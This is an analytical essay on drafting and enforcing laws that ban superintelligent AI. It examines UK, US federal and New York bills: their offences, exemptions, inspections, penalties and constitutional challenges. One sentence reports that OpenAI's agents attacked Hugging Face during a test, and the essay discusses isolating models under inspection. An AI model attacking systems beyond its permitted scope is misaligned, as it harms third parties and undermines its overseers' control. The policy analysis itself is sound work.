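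Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 banned a specific act, regardless of motive. Its single offence was placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". A jury had to decide only whether the defendant had done this, and perhaps whether the defendant knew how the embryo had been made. The Act did not ban cloning for research, and in 2004 the British regulator licensed scientists in Newcastle to make cloned embryos for that purpose.

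A British act of 1990 already regulated embryos, but it described them in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks of the ruling. In 2003 the House of Lords decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos all along. A drafter who defines AI by the way engineers build it now, for instance by reference to "training", risks a similar ruling that AI built another way falls outside the ban, with less time to correct the law.

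Cloning suits a ban of this kind because every cloned baby has to pass through one easily described step, and nothing irreversible happens before it. AI development has no step quite like that. Publishing a model is irreversible, but supporters of a ban think that the danger may begin months earlier, inside the company. The nearest equivalent is starting a training run above a fixed limit, which a court can establish without asking anyone's reasons. A sound act would use that as its main offence and add a second offence for dangerous systems that fall below the limit:

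> A person who trains, runs, acquires or distributes a banned system commits an offence if the person is aware of a substantial risk that it is, or will become, a banned system. A person who supplies money, chips or computing services commits an offence if, and only if, the person knows that the recipient is training or running a banned system.

The volunteer programmer and the ordinary cloud company are both safe under this wording.

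### Exemptions and what they cost

ControlAI's draft has no exemption for safety research, which could hamper people trying to measure the danger. Testers often train a model further to see how good at hacking it could become, because someone who stole it might do the same. Even though these testers want to prevent a disaster, they could commit the main offence, like the security company that trains a model to break into networks.

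A general exemption for safety research would be worse, because OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and either could describe most of its research that way. An exemption is easier to police if it lists activities, such as testing a finished model without changing it or studying its internal workings. For riskier tests, in which the tester deliberately makes a copy of the model more dangerous, the regulator could issue a permit for that copy and require its destruction afterwards. This would slow some useful research, especially in small academic groups.

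AI laws often exempt the military, but an extinction ban should not. If the armed forces may build what companies may not, a company can continue its work by taking a defence contract. Other countries will also assume that the military is building the banned systems. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for "protective" purposes, and outsiders find it hard to tell defensive research from weapons research. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

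The British draft binds the Crown, so the ban would also apply to the Ministry of Defence. Many British acts bind the Crown but spare it from prosecution, and this draft has no such exception. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI calls AI in general "vital for defence" and says the organisation's draft for the US Congress would let other defence work continue. This approach protects the armed forces through the definition of the banned system instead of an exemption. It works only if the definition is narrow, because generals will want models that are very good at hacking.

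By contrast, section 530 of New York's bill lets the secretary authorise a prohibited system, after a public hearing, if the state alone develops and uses it or if someone else does so under the state's "substantial, continuous oversight". This may be defensible for data theft or predictive policing, where the main worry is misuse and a government is at least answerable to voters. But in the findings at the start of the same part, the legislature declares that once the source code of such a system exists, "no oversight, law, rule, regulation or existing technologies" can sufficiently prevent its misuse. If that is true, the exemption allows systems that the state cannot make safe.

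Another flaw in the exemption is that it overrides the prohibition in subdivision one but does not mention the felony in subdivision four. On a literal reading, a state employee who knowingly ran an authorised system could therefore commit a felony by doing her job. A court would surely avoid that result, but adding a cross-reference to subdivision four would fix the problem.

Some official access is unavoidable all the same. The British draft lets inspectors operate and test a suspicious system, while clause 9 forbids anyone to operate a superintelligence and makes no exception for them. An inspector who ran a seized system knowing that it might qualify could be taking a legal risk as well as a physical one. The smallest exemption that solves this is something like:

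> The regulator, and people acting on its written instructions, may hold and run a banned system only for as long as it takes to establish what the system can do and to destroy it.

Even this could leave a government office holding a superintelligence while its own military presses officials to keep it a little longer. A limit of, say, 30 days, which only a court could extend, would make it harder to keep it past that point.

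## Finding, stopping and punishing violations

The threat of punishment works badly as a deterrent to building a banned AI system, because if the system kills everyone, nobody will be left to prosecute its developers. Developers who are sure their system is safe don't expect a conviction either. A long sentence deters them only if they think the authorities will catch them before they finish. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and for this offence the authorities have to catch developers early.

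ControlAI's draft of the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains fairly full powers to find, stop and punish violations. To see how they would work, suppose a London company rents 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a large cloud supplier and starts training a model that some of its engineers think could outwit the police and the army.

### How the government would find out

Suppliers of computing capacity have the first chance to notice a violation. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary can designate suppliers, starting with those that have a significant share of the national total. Each designated supplier must keep a register of its customers, how much capacity each has and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". It must also send in regular returns listing any customer whose share of the supplier's capacity exceeds a percentage set by ministers.

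The return should list every customer that rents more than a fixed number of chips, rather than a percentage of the supplier's chips. If ministers choose 5% and the supplier has 100,000 chips, the London company would not be listed, because its 4,000 chips are only 4% of the total. Running at half their top speed, those chips could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month with 8-bit numbers, or about two months with 16-bit numbers. A university that rents 12 chips from a supplier with 200 would be listed, because it has 6%. Officials should also add up the figures from different suppliers in case a customer has divided its order.

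Suppliers also have no duty to ask what the chips are for. British banks must check who their customers are and what they want an account for, and a drafter could copy that rule for large orders of chips. Money-laundering law also makes it a crime for a bank to warn a customer that it has reported a suspicion. ControlAI's draft requires suppliers to report suspicions but does not prohibit them from warning the customer, who could then move the model abroad. A supplier that fails to report faces a civil penalty, but clause 21 does not set a maximum or specify who imposes the penalty.

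### Testing the model unobserved

After a report, the Home Secretary can order a "challenge inspection" under clause 25. An inspector can then enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant, examine equipment and records, and demand explanations. Private homes are exempt. This gap is tolerable because police could get a normal search warrant for a house, and an ordinary house couldn't power many chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, draw about 22 kilowatts, which is close to the limit of an ordinary British house's electricity supply.

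The inspector can also make the company provide access to the model, and can forbid the company to watch or record the tests. The ban on watching or recording is sensible because a company that knew the questions could train its next model to pass the tests. It will be hard to enforce while the model runs on machines the company controls, since these keep logs by default.

The same secrecy could damage a later prosecution. Clause 25 lets the Home Secretary disclose only general conclusions from the tests, while clause 37 lets prosecutors use information from inspections. If clause 25 overrides clause 37 in court, the jury would hear that the model failed but not what it did, and a judge might well exclude evidence that the defence could not examine.

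Testing is also risky, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The draft sets no conditions for isolating the model while an inspector works on it. It also lets inspectors take copies of any data they find, including a model's weights. The act should require inspectors to test the model in isolation and forbid them to copy weights without written permission.

### Orders to stop

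The Home Secretary can stop the project in two ways. The first is a suspension notice under clause 26, which the Home Secretary can issue if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or is likely to, and that carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The second is an emergency direction under clause 29, which requires no breach. The Home Secretary can issue one if a precursor skill, such as hacking, is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and the direction is needed to deal with that risk. A direction lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after reviewing the case and giving Parliament reasons.

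Oddly, the emergency power has stronger safeguards than the suspension notice, which has no maximum length and requires no statement to Parliament. A minister could therefore avoid an awkward debate by issuing a ten-year notice instead. Neither clause provides a right of appeal. The company could ask for judicial review, but the court would normally consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the model was dangerous.

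Alex Sobel's earlier kill-switch amendment was better in both respects. It allowed a challenge in the High Court. And while a suspension notice expires without conditions, Computer Weekly reported that data centres under Sobel's amendment would have to take measures against a repeat and introduce monitoring before they restarted.

Ignoring either order carries at most two years in prison. Disobedience is the easiest offence in the draft to prove, since the prosecutor needs only the order and the server logs, and it happens at the most dangerous moment. A drafter could replace both powers with one:

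> The regulator may order a person to stop training or running an AI system if it reasonably suspects an offence under this Act. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 28 days unless a court extends it. A person who knowingly disobeys it is liable to up to 14 years in prison.

The court should have to decide only whether the suspicion is reasonable, because nobody may be able to prove the danger in 28 days.

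### Who should decide

A minister can act within hours and answers to Parliament, but is unlikely to understand the evidence. Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority. The obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

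Des Browne, a former defence secretary, complains that the institute cannot protect the country because it evaluates models only on a voluntary basis (*The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, RUSI). But companies may be open with the institute partly because it can't punish them. If it became the enforcer, they might show it only what the law required, and it couldn't demand to see a model it didn't know existed. British aviation deals with this problem by having one body investigate accidents without assigning blame and another enforce the rules.

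The draft provides no money for enforcement, including the inspectors' salaries. The Commons cannot agree to new spending in a bill until a minister moves a money resolution, and the government opposes this bill.

Enforcement against the government is doubtful too. The two parts of the draft that contain the prohibitions expressly bind the Crown, but Part 4, which contains the inspections, stop orders and penalties, has no such clause. British courts presume that an act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In *Black* (2017), the Supreme Court held for this reason that the smoking ban did not apply in state prisons. If the Ministry of Defence broke the AI ban, it would therefore have a good argument for refusing to admit an inspector.

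The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make a new Department of Artificial Intelligence responsible for enforcement. After an initial pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). According to Tom's Guide, the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

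A specialist department would have more expertise than the Home Office, but its head would serve under the president, and a hostile president could appoint someone who never enforced the act. The Standard reports that the department's secretary would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year, so a secretary who disliked the law might raise it until it covered almost nothing. The pause lasts until the department is "fully staffed", which few government departments are. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by declaring a small staff complete. It would be better for the pause to end when the department has a fixed number of qualified inspectors.

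### Working out the British fine

Under clause 17, an individual who builds or runs a superintelligence faces a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the basic maximum is £2 billion. Its average daily turnover is about £55 million, so each further day could cost another £2.7 million. The table gives the maximum for smaller companies.

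| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum basic fine | Maximum for each further day |
|---|---|---|
| None | £18 million | None |
| £180 million | £18 million | £25,000 |
| £2 billion | £200 million | £274,000 |
| £20 billion | £2 billion | £2.7 million |

The first row shows a serious weakness. An AI start-up may raise a billion pounds before it sells anything, and an £18 million fine would be less than 2% of that. A large company could limit its fine in the same way by putting the project in a subsidiary with no customers, because the draft counts only the turnover of the "person" convicted. The clause should use the turnover of the whole corporate group or, for companies with little revenue, the money they have raised.

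Forfeiture may hurt more. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the weights, training data, code, research records and computers relevant to the offence. It must then order their destruction, except for anything investigators need. Destroying the weights makes sense, although nobody can prove that no copy survives. The computers in this case belong to the cloud supplier, and destroying them would waste 4,000 chips worth roughly $125 million. The clause does not protect an owner who knew nothing about the crime.

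Forfeiture also has to wait for the conviction, which could take years. An emergency direction can require "such other steps" as the Home Secretary considers necessary and proportionate, which might include moving the weights into official custody. The act should provide for that explicitly.

### The American corporate death penalty

The sponsors of the US bill compare its maximum of 20 years in prison with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law is harsher in some cases, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the unlicensed development of an atomic weapon. Employees who don't make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The ban may worry an engineer more than a distant chance of prison, and it takes a skilled person away from the work.

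Under the "corporate death penalty", a company must dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk. This avoids the British problem, where a rich company can pay the fine. But a liquidator normally sells a dissolved company's assets to pay its creditors, and the most valuable asset here could be the banned model. The bill also allows forfeiture of assets and intellectual property, which a court would need to order before the liquidator started work.

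A dissolution is also very hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the shredding of documents about its client Enron. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its staff and clients. Since then, American prosecutors have often chosen to settle with large companies rather than take them to trial. They might hesitate to seek a penalty that would destroy a company with thousands of employees, and its managers would know this.

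### Small errors that disable enforcement

Clause 13(9) of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to ignore the precautions that ministers prescribe for AI developers. Clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection creates no offence and only requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment. Read literally, the draft states no penalty for the offence in clause 13(9).

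A court could probably correct this misprint. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges may correct a statute if they are sure of its purpose, of the drafter's mistake, and of what Parliament would have written. Clause 13 contains only one offence, and the heading of clause 20 refers to failure to comply with precautions, so the intention is clear. But the Lords also warned that courts may have to refrain from making such corrections to criminal statutes, and a defendant's appeals on the point could take a year or two.

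It is unconfirmed whether the bill Sobel introduced corrects the number. The one-word change in clause 3 shows that at least part of the text was revised, but Out-Law News does not quote clause 20.

Clause 20 sets the fine at the greater of "a prescribed amount" and "a prescribed percentage" of turnover. Ministers may set both figures by regulations but don't have to, and until they do, the fine is effectively zero. A drafter should write default figures into the act.

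The draft has several other slips, some of them harmless.

| Clause | Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 25 | They refer to clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections | Little, since the meaning is obvious |
| 25 | The listed grounds for inspection omit suspicion that someone is running a superintelligence | The company could challenge the inspection |
| 26 | A suspension notice requires a risk of contributing to *development* | It may not stop a finished system |
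| 24 | Whistle-blowers get immunity only from prosecution under "this Part", meaning Part 4 | They may still face the main offence, in Part 2 |
| 24 and 40 | The act takes effect after three months, but ministers have six to set up whistle-blower protection | Up to three months without protection |
| 34 | Emergency exercises start once plans are "published", but nothing requires publication | The exercises might never start |

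The whistle-blower error is the worst of these. The immunity applies only to "this Part", meaning Part 4. It might protect an engineer charged under clause 22, which is in Part 4 and makes employees liable for their company's crime. But prosecutors could avoid the immunity by charging her directly under clause 7 with facilitating a superintelligence, and her lawyer would have to warn her about this before she reported anything. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would fix the error.

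### Why a company would keep quiet

Clause 23 requires ministers to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop companies from reporting accidents. To get immunity from prosecution, a company must show that it took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. But immunity may not be enough to make a company report.

Suppose the company with a £20 billion turnover discovers that its new model, worth £5 billion to it, has accidentally become a banned system. If it reports this, it escapes the £2 billion fine but loses the model. If it keeps quiet and is found out, it loses both, a total of £7 billion. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 71%. The prospect of prison may persuade the directors to report, but they can also tell themselves that the test results were ambiguous.

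The penalties for concealment do little to deter it. Hiding or falsifying the information that suppliers and developers must provide carries up to two years in prison, as does obstructing an inspector. A director who is guilty of the main offence faces life in prison, and so has good reason to risk the shorter sentence for obstruction. British drink-driving law avoids this problem by punishing a driver who refuses a breath test as severely as one who fails it. An AI act could let the court sentence someone who destroyed evidence as if the evidence had proved the suspected offence, provided the prosecution shows that the person destroyed it to prevent that proof.

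Employees are a better source than companies because they don't own the model. The British draft would give them secure, anonymous channels and make retaliation a crime. It could also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistle-blowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a £2 billion fine would earn them at least £200 million. Rewards this large would tempt some people to make false reports, but they would also make it very risky to run a secret project with hundreds of staff.

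Clause 23 also reduces liability for anyone who informs on another offender before coming under investigation. Competition law has a stronger version, in which the first member of a cartel to confess can escape punishment and the others get less leniency. Copying it would give each partner in an illegal project a reason to report before the others did.

### If the work moves abroad

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom, so a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place there. The draft probably still applies if the London company's engineers stay in London and rent chips in Iceland, but it does not apply if the whole team moves to Dublin, even if every member is British and the money comes from London.

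The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals and companies wherever they act. One sentence modelled on it would stop a British team from avoiding the AI ban by moving its work abroad, though British police would still need another government's help to arrest anyone there.

The most serious objection to a national ban is that development would move abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could transfer the research to California. Britain would lose the jobs, and a superintelligence built in California would be just as dangerous to people in Britain. The ban could increase the danger if the work moved somewhere with weaker rules. Suppose it stops one of three equally dangerous projects, and the other two move abroad, where each becomes 50% more dangerous. The total risk would be the same as before the ban.

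Supporters reply that a national ban is the first step towards an international one. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states, and he argues that no government has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Miotti proposes starting with bilateral agreements, backed by a policy of deterring development anywhere. Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not bring about an international agreement on its own.

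Landmine bans followed this sequence. Belgium banned anti-personnel landmines in 1995, and 122 states signed a treaty against them two years later. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. A landmine treaty can still save many lives without them, but a treaty on superintelligence would leave out the countries most likely to build it if the United States and China did not join.

Clause 32 of the draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections, enforcement and measures to make other states join. Clause 33 adds at least one ministerial meeting every six months and talks with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The clause does not mention China, though the minister may include other governments. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but it could hardly order a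 minister to succeed, and British judges are reluctant to supervise diplomacy. The clause is mostly useful because it gives Parliament something to ask about when it receives the annual report on the negotiations required by clause 35.

In case the ban fails, clause 34 of the draft also requires plans for a superintelligence built anywhere. The plans must cover the armed forces, intelligence services and police, as well as the continuity of government. Under the draft's definition, a superintelligence could overcome those bodies, so the plans would be most useful before the system was finished.

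The government refused to support the bill, but Andy Burnham, the prime minister, later called for a different kind of international agreement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its guardrails include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The compact would not satisfy clause 32, which requires an agreement whose main purpose is prohibition, but it might still produce the shared tests and incident reports that inspectors would need to enforce a ban.

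The US bill would make an international ban American policy and support it with export controls. Those controls give the bill more force than the British duty because so many advanced chips are designed in America. HK01 reported that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to take up the ban on the first day of the new session. But the president conducts treaty negotiations, and Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence.

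## Whether the ban would survive in court

A company that received an order to stop training would probably challenge the law as well as the order. American judges can refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, or a state statute that federal law overrides. British judges can't set aside an Act of Parliament, but they can read it narrowly.

### Vagueness in *Johnson* and *Dimaya*

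An American criminal law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The rule comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds both Congress and the states. The closest precedent for a ban on AI that threatens extinction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), because the law in that case also based punishment on a risk.

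Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The normal maximum was ten years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act set a minimum of 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That term included any crime involving conduct that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that Johnson's earlier offence of possessing a sawn-off shotgun counted as a violent felony.

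Under earlier rulings, a judge applying those words had to ignore what the defendant had done and picture the "ordinary case" of the crime. When the Court did this for attempted burglary in 2007, the majority imagined a guard or a homeowner confronting an armed burglar, while a dissent imagined the occupant shouting "Who's there?" and the burglar running away. Nobody could show which version was ordinary. The judge then had to decide whether the imagined risk was "serious", without knowing how much risk that meant. In Johnson's case, the Court held that these two uncertainties together made the wording void. It had considered the clause five times in nine years without finding a workable test.

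The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). James Dimaya, a lawful resident from the Philippines, faced deportation over two burglaries under a law covering any felony that "by its nature" involved "a substantial risk" of physical force. The government argued that this law was clearer than the one in Johnson's case. Five justices disagreed, because judges still had to imagine an ordinary burglary and then decide whether its risk met an undefined threshold.

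Neither decision threatens ordinary endangerment laws. Dozens of criminal statutes use phrases such as "substantial risk", "grave risk" and "unreasonable risk", and California's SB 1047 also used "unreasonable risk". The U.S. Supreme Court said it did not doubt that such laws are generally constitutional, because a jury applies them to what one defendant did on a particular occasion.

### Which side "threatens the extinction" falls on

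The test clause has the advantage of concerning a real system that the defendant built. A jury could examine the model, its test results and the server logs instead of imagining an ordinary AI project.

But those facts don't settle the question, because the jury would also have to predict what the system might do later, perhaps after somebody had copied it or given it new tools, with no record of past extinctions to reason from. In *Johnson*, the Court complained that judges had to imagine how a crime "subsequently plays out", and it asked how remote an injury could be and still count. Justice Thomas agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand, but on the narrower ground that possessing a shotgun was too remote from any injury, because nobody is in danger until someone decides to use it. A developer could likewise argue that a model stored on a disk endangers nobody until someone decides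 to run it.

The number of possible readings is a worse problem. The Court thought it normal for judges to disagree about hard cases under a clear law, but it saw disagreement about what kind of inquiry the law required as much stronger evidence of vagueness. "Threatens" has four plausible meanings and "the extinction of organic life" has two, so the test clause could describe eight different offences, none with a minimum level of risk.

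The prosecution could not save the clause by pointing to an obviously guilty defendant, such as a cult that builds a machine to kill everyone. The Court held in Johnson's case that a vague law is not valid merely because some conduct clearly violates it. It cited a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable.

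A judge might instead save the clause by choosing one meaning for it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks, the subject of most earlier prosecutions under it. The test clause has no earlier prosecutions to show a court which meaning to choose, so the court would probably strike it down.

The "catastrophic danger" clause suggested earlier, with its "substantial and unjustified risk" of a million deaths, is much safer because it uses familiar words, quantifies the harm and concerns the defendant's own system. The proposed replacement for the British definition is somewhat more vulnerable to challenge, because it requires the court to assume that the safeguards have failed. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court rejected a law that made companies guess what their goods would have cost in a market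 that didn't exist. The proposed definition at least specifies the hypothetical conditions, and testers could reproduce many of them by removing the safeguards. An American version should require such a test where one is practical.

New York's A 3356 has several vague passages. Section 530's ban on inflicting "emotional harm" resembles the law the Supreme Court struck down in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), which prohibited groups on the pavement from annoying people passing by. The bill's ethical code, "binding" on everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, includes a rule that an AI system "should provide equitable outcomes", but a developer can't tell from this which outcomes would break the law.

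The bill's definition of "high-risk" combines general words about significant harm with ten examples, which range from autonomous weapons to software that stores patient records. The examples are too varied to help anyone interpret the general words. In *Johnson*, Justice Scalia compared this kind of drafting to a list of "shades of red" that includes navy blue.

Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, so a licensing scheme could be worded more loosely than a criminal ban. But in *Dimaya*, four justices applied the criminal standard to deportation, a civil matter, because its consequences are so severe. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that courts should often be more lenient with civil laws. A company facing dissolution, the "corporate death penalty" in the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would argue that this penalty is as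 severe as deportation.

### How a mental element can save unclear words

A law that would otherwise be too vague can survive if it punishes only knowing violations. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a company's truck carrying an explosive liquid had blown up in the Holland Tunnel in New York and injured about 60 people. A federal regulation told drivers of such trucks to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", and the company argued that nobody could know what this meant. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had deliberately failed to look for one.

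An offence that requires awareness of a substantial risk works in the same way. An engineer who has written a memo about the danger can hardly claim that the law took her by surprise. The test clause doesn't specify a mental element, so courts would probably read one into it, but that would not settle which of the eight offences the engineer had to know she was committing.

The word "knowingly" in A 3356's felony provision does little to fix the vagueness if a defendant only has to know that the system exists. The bill's written demand to stop gives the recipient clear notice, but it doesn't prevent arbitrary enforcement, because the secretary of state could still send the demand to one company and ignore its rival.

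### Code as speech

Developers could also argue that a ban restricts free speech. The usual starting point is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the human-readable source code of an encryption program he had written. The government classed such software as a munition and told him to get an export licence first. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that his code was expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule requiring permission before speaking. The scheme lacked the safeguards such rules need, including firm deadlines and prompt court review.

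The decision is famous but has limited value as precedent, because the court withdrew it within months to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Later judges have agreed that code can be speech but have let governments regulate what it does. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, took this approach. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It held that the order was lawful because it targeted the program's function, even if the code might also convey ideas to a programmer.

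A limit on training would be fairly easy to defend. Training is mostly multiplication, and a cap of 10²⁴ operations applies regardless of what the model will output. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card in protest, the government may regulate conduct that is partly expressive if it has an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Preventing mass death is obviously an important enough interest.

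Developers could reply that a language model's main product is text, and that courts are suspicious of special burdens on the tools of speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A cap that only the biggest AI companies reach looks a little similar. But the cap has a far better justification, because it is meant to prevent a danger, and Minnesota did not claim that ink was dangerous. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it was at an early stage of the case.

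A ban on publishing would face a much harder test. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so they are less like speech than source code is, and no American appeals court appears to have decided whether weights count as speech. A research paper clearly counts, so if "develop" or "facilitate" covered a professor who published a faster training method, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

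The government has at least once persuaded a court to temporarily block the publication of dangerous technical information. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A secret training method would probably leak in much the same way.

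New York State Assembly bill A 3356 closely resembles the scheme that Bernstein fought. A licensee that rewrites its system must submit the new source code, and the secretary has 180 business days to approve or reject it, with a possible extension of another 180 days, for a total of about 14 months. The secretary may also forbid any person to see a licensee's source code. This requires a written justification, but the bill does not list which reasons are sufficient.

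The bill's findings declare that the state has "a compelling interest" in preventing the creation of certain systems. This helps the bill's defence because strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest, although a court would judge for itself whether the state has one. The findings also refer to the "moral well-being of the state". A developer could quote those words as evidence that New York wanted to suppress ideas, so the drafter should delete them.

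### How far one state can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses in other states. Companies used to argue that a state also may not pass a law whose main practical effect is outside its borders. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely ended that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the costs fell mostly on farmers outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it treated producers inside and outside the state alike.

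A state could therefore probably forbid companies to supply a banned AI system to its residents, wherever they built it. It is less clear that a state other than Texas could forbid a Texan company to train a model in Texas, because the Court in the pork case distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere with no connection to the state. The test clause uses the words "No person" without mentioning a place. A New York court would probably limit the clause to conduct with some link to New York, but the drafter should state that limit in the text.

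Section 530 of A 3356 limits its reach with the words "within the state". A less carefully drafted provision requires the department of state to make rules that prevent the use of unlicensed high-risk systems "from this state to other states" and in the opposite direction. Keeping systems out of New York resembles the pork law, but stopping a New York company from serving customers in Ohio, where the system may be legal, is harder to defend.

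A company might argue that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefit. For an extinction ban this argument has some force, since New Yorkers gain little if the same system appears in California six months later. The challenge in the pork case failed, though the justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh such different things against each other. A federal ban avoids this issue. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own use because of the combined effect on a national market. Training a large model on thousands of purchased chips is much more obviously commercial.

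### The executive order on state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI rules also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

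The order does not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and valid regulations that an agency makes under a statute override state law, but a president's instructions to his own staff do not. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has made this argument since the order appeared, and he is right about the basic rule. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, but a policy statement does not bind a court either.

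Lawsuits can still change state laws without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court decided the case. A state with an extinction ban should expect a similar suit, in which the task force could use the speech and commerce arguments described above.

### The bills in Congress

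Congress can override state law, but it had not done so for AI by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a narrower restriction on state laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI.

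This version would invalidate the test clause, because states could no longer regulate development. An offence of operating a banned system might survive. A state can prepare for such a law by putting development and operation in separate sections, though a ban that applies only to operation may come too late to prevent the harm.

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that one of its aims was to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. An outright state ban on development is none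 of these, so on a literal reading it would survive. A developer would argue that Congress had decided to let companies build such models under supervision, and that a state ban would defeat this purpose. This is a serious argument, because courts do strike down state laws that obstruct a federal scheme.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. A ban sounds more protective than an audit, but the revised act would need to specify that it counts as more protective and who decides such questions.

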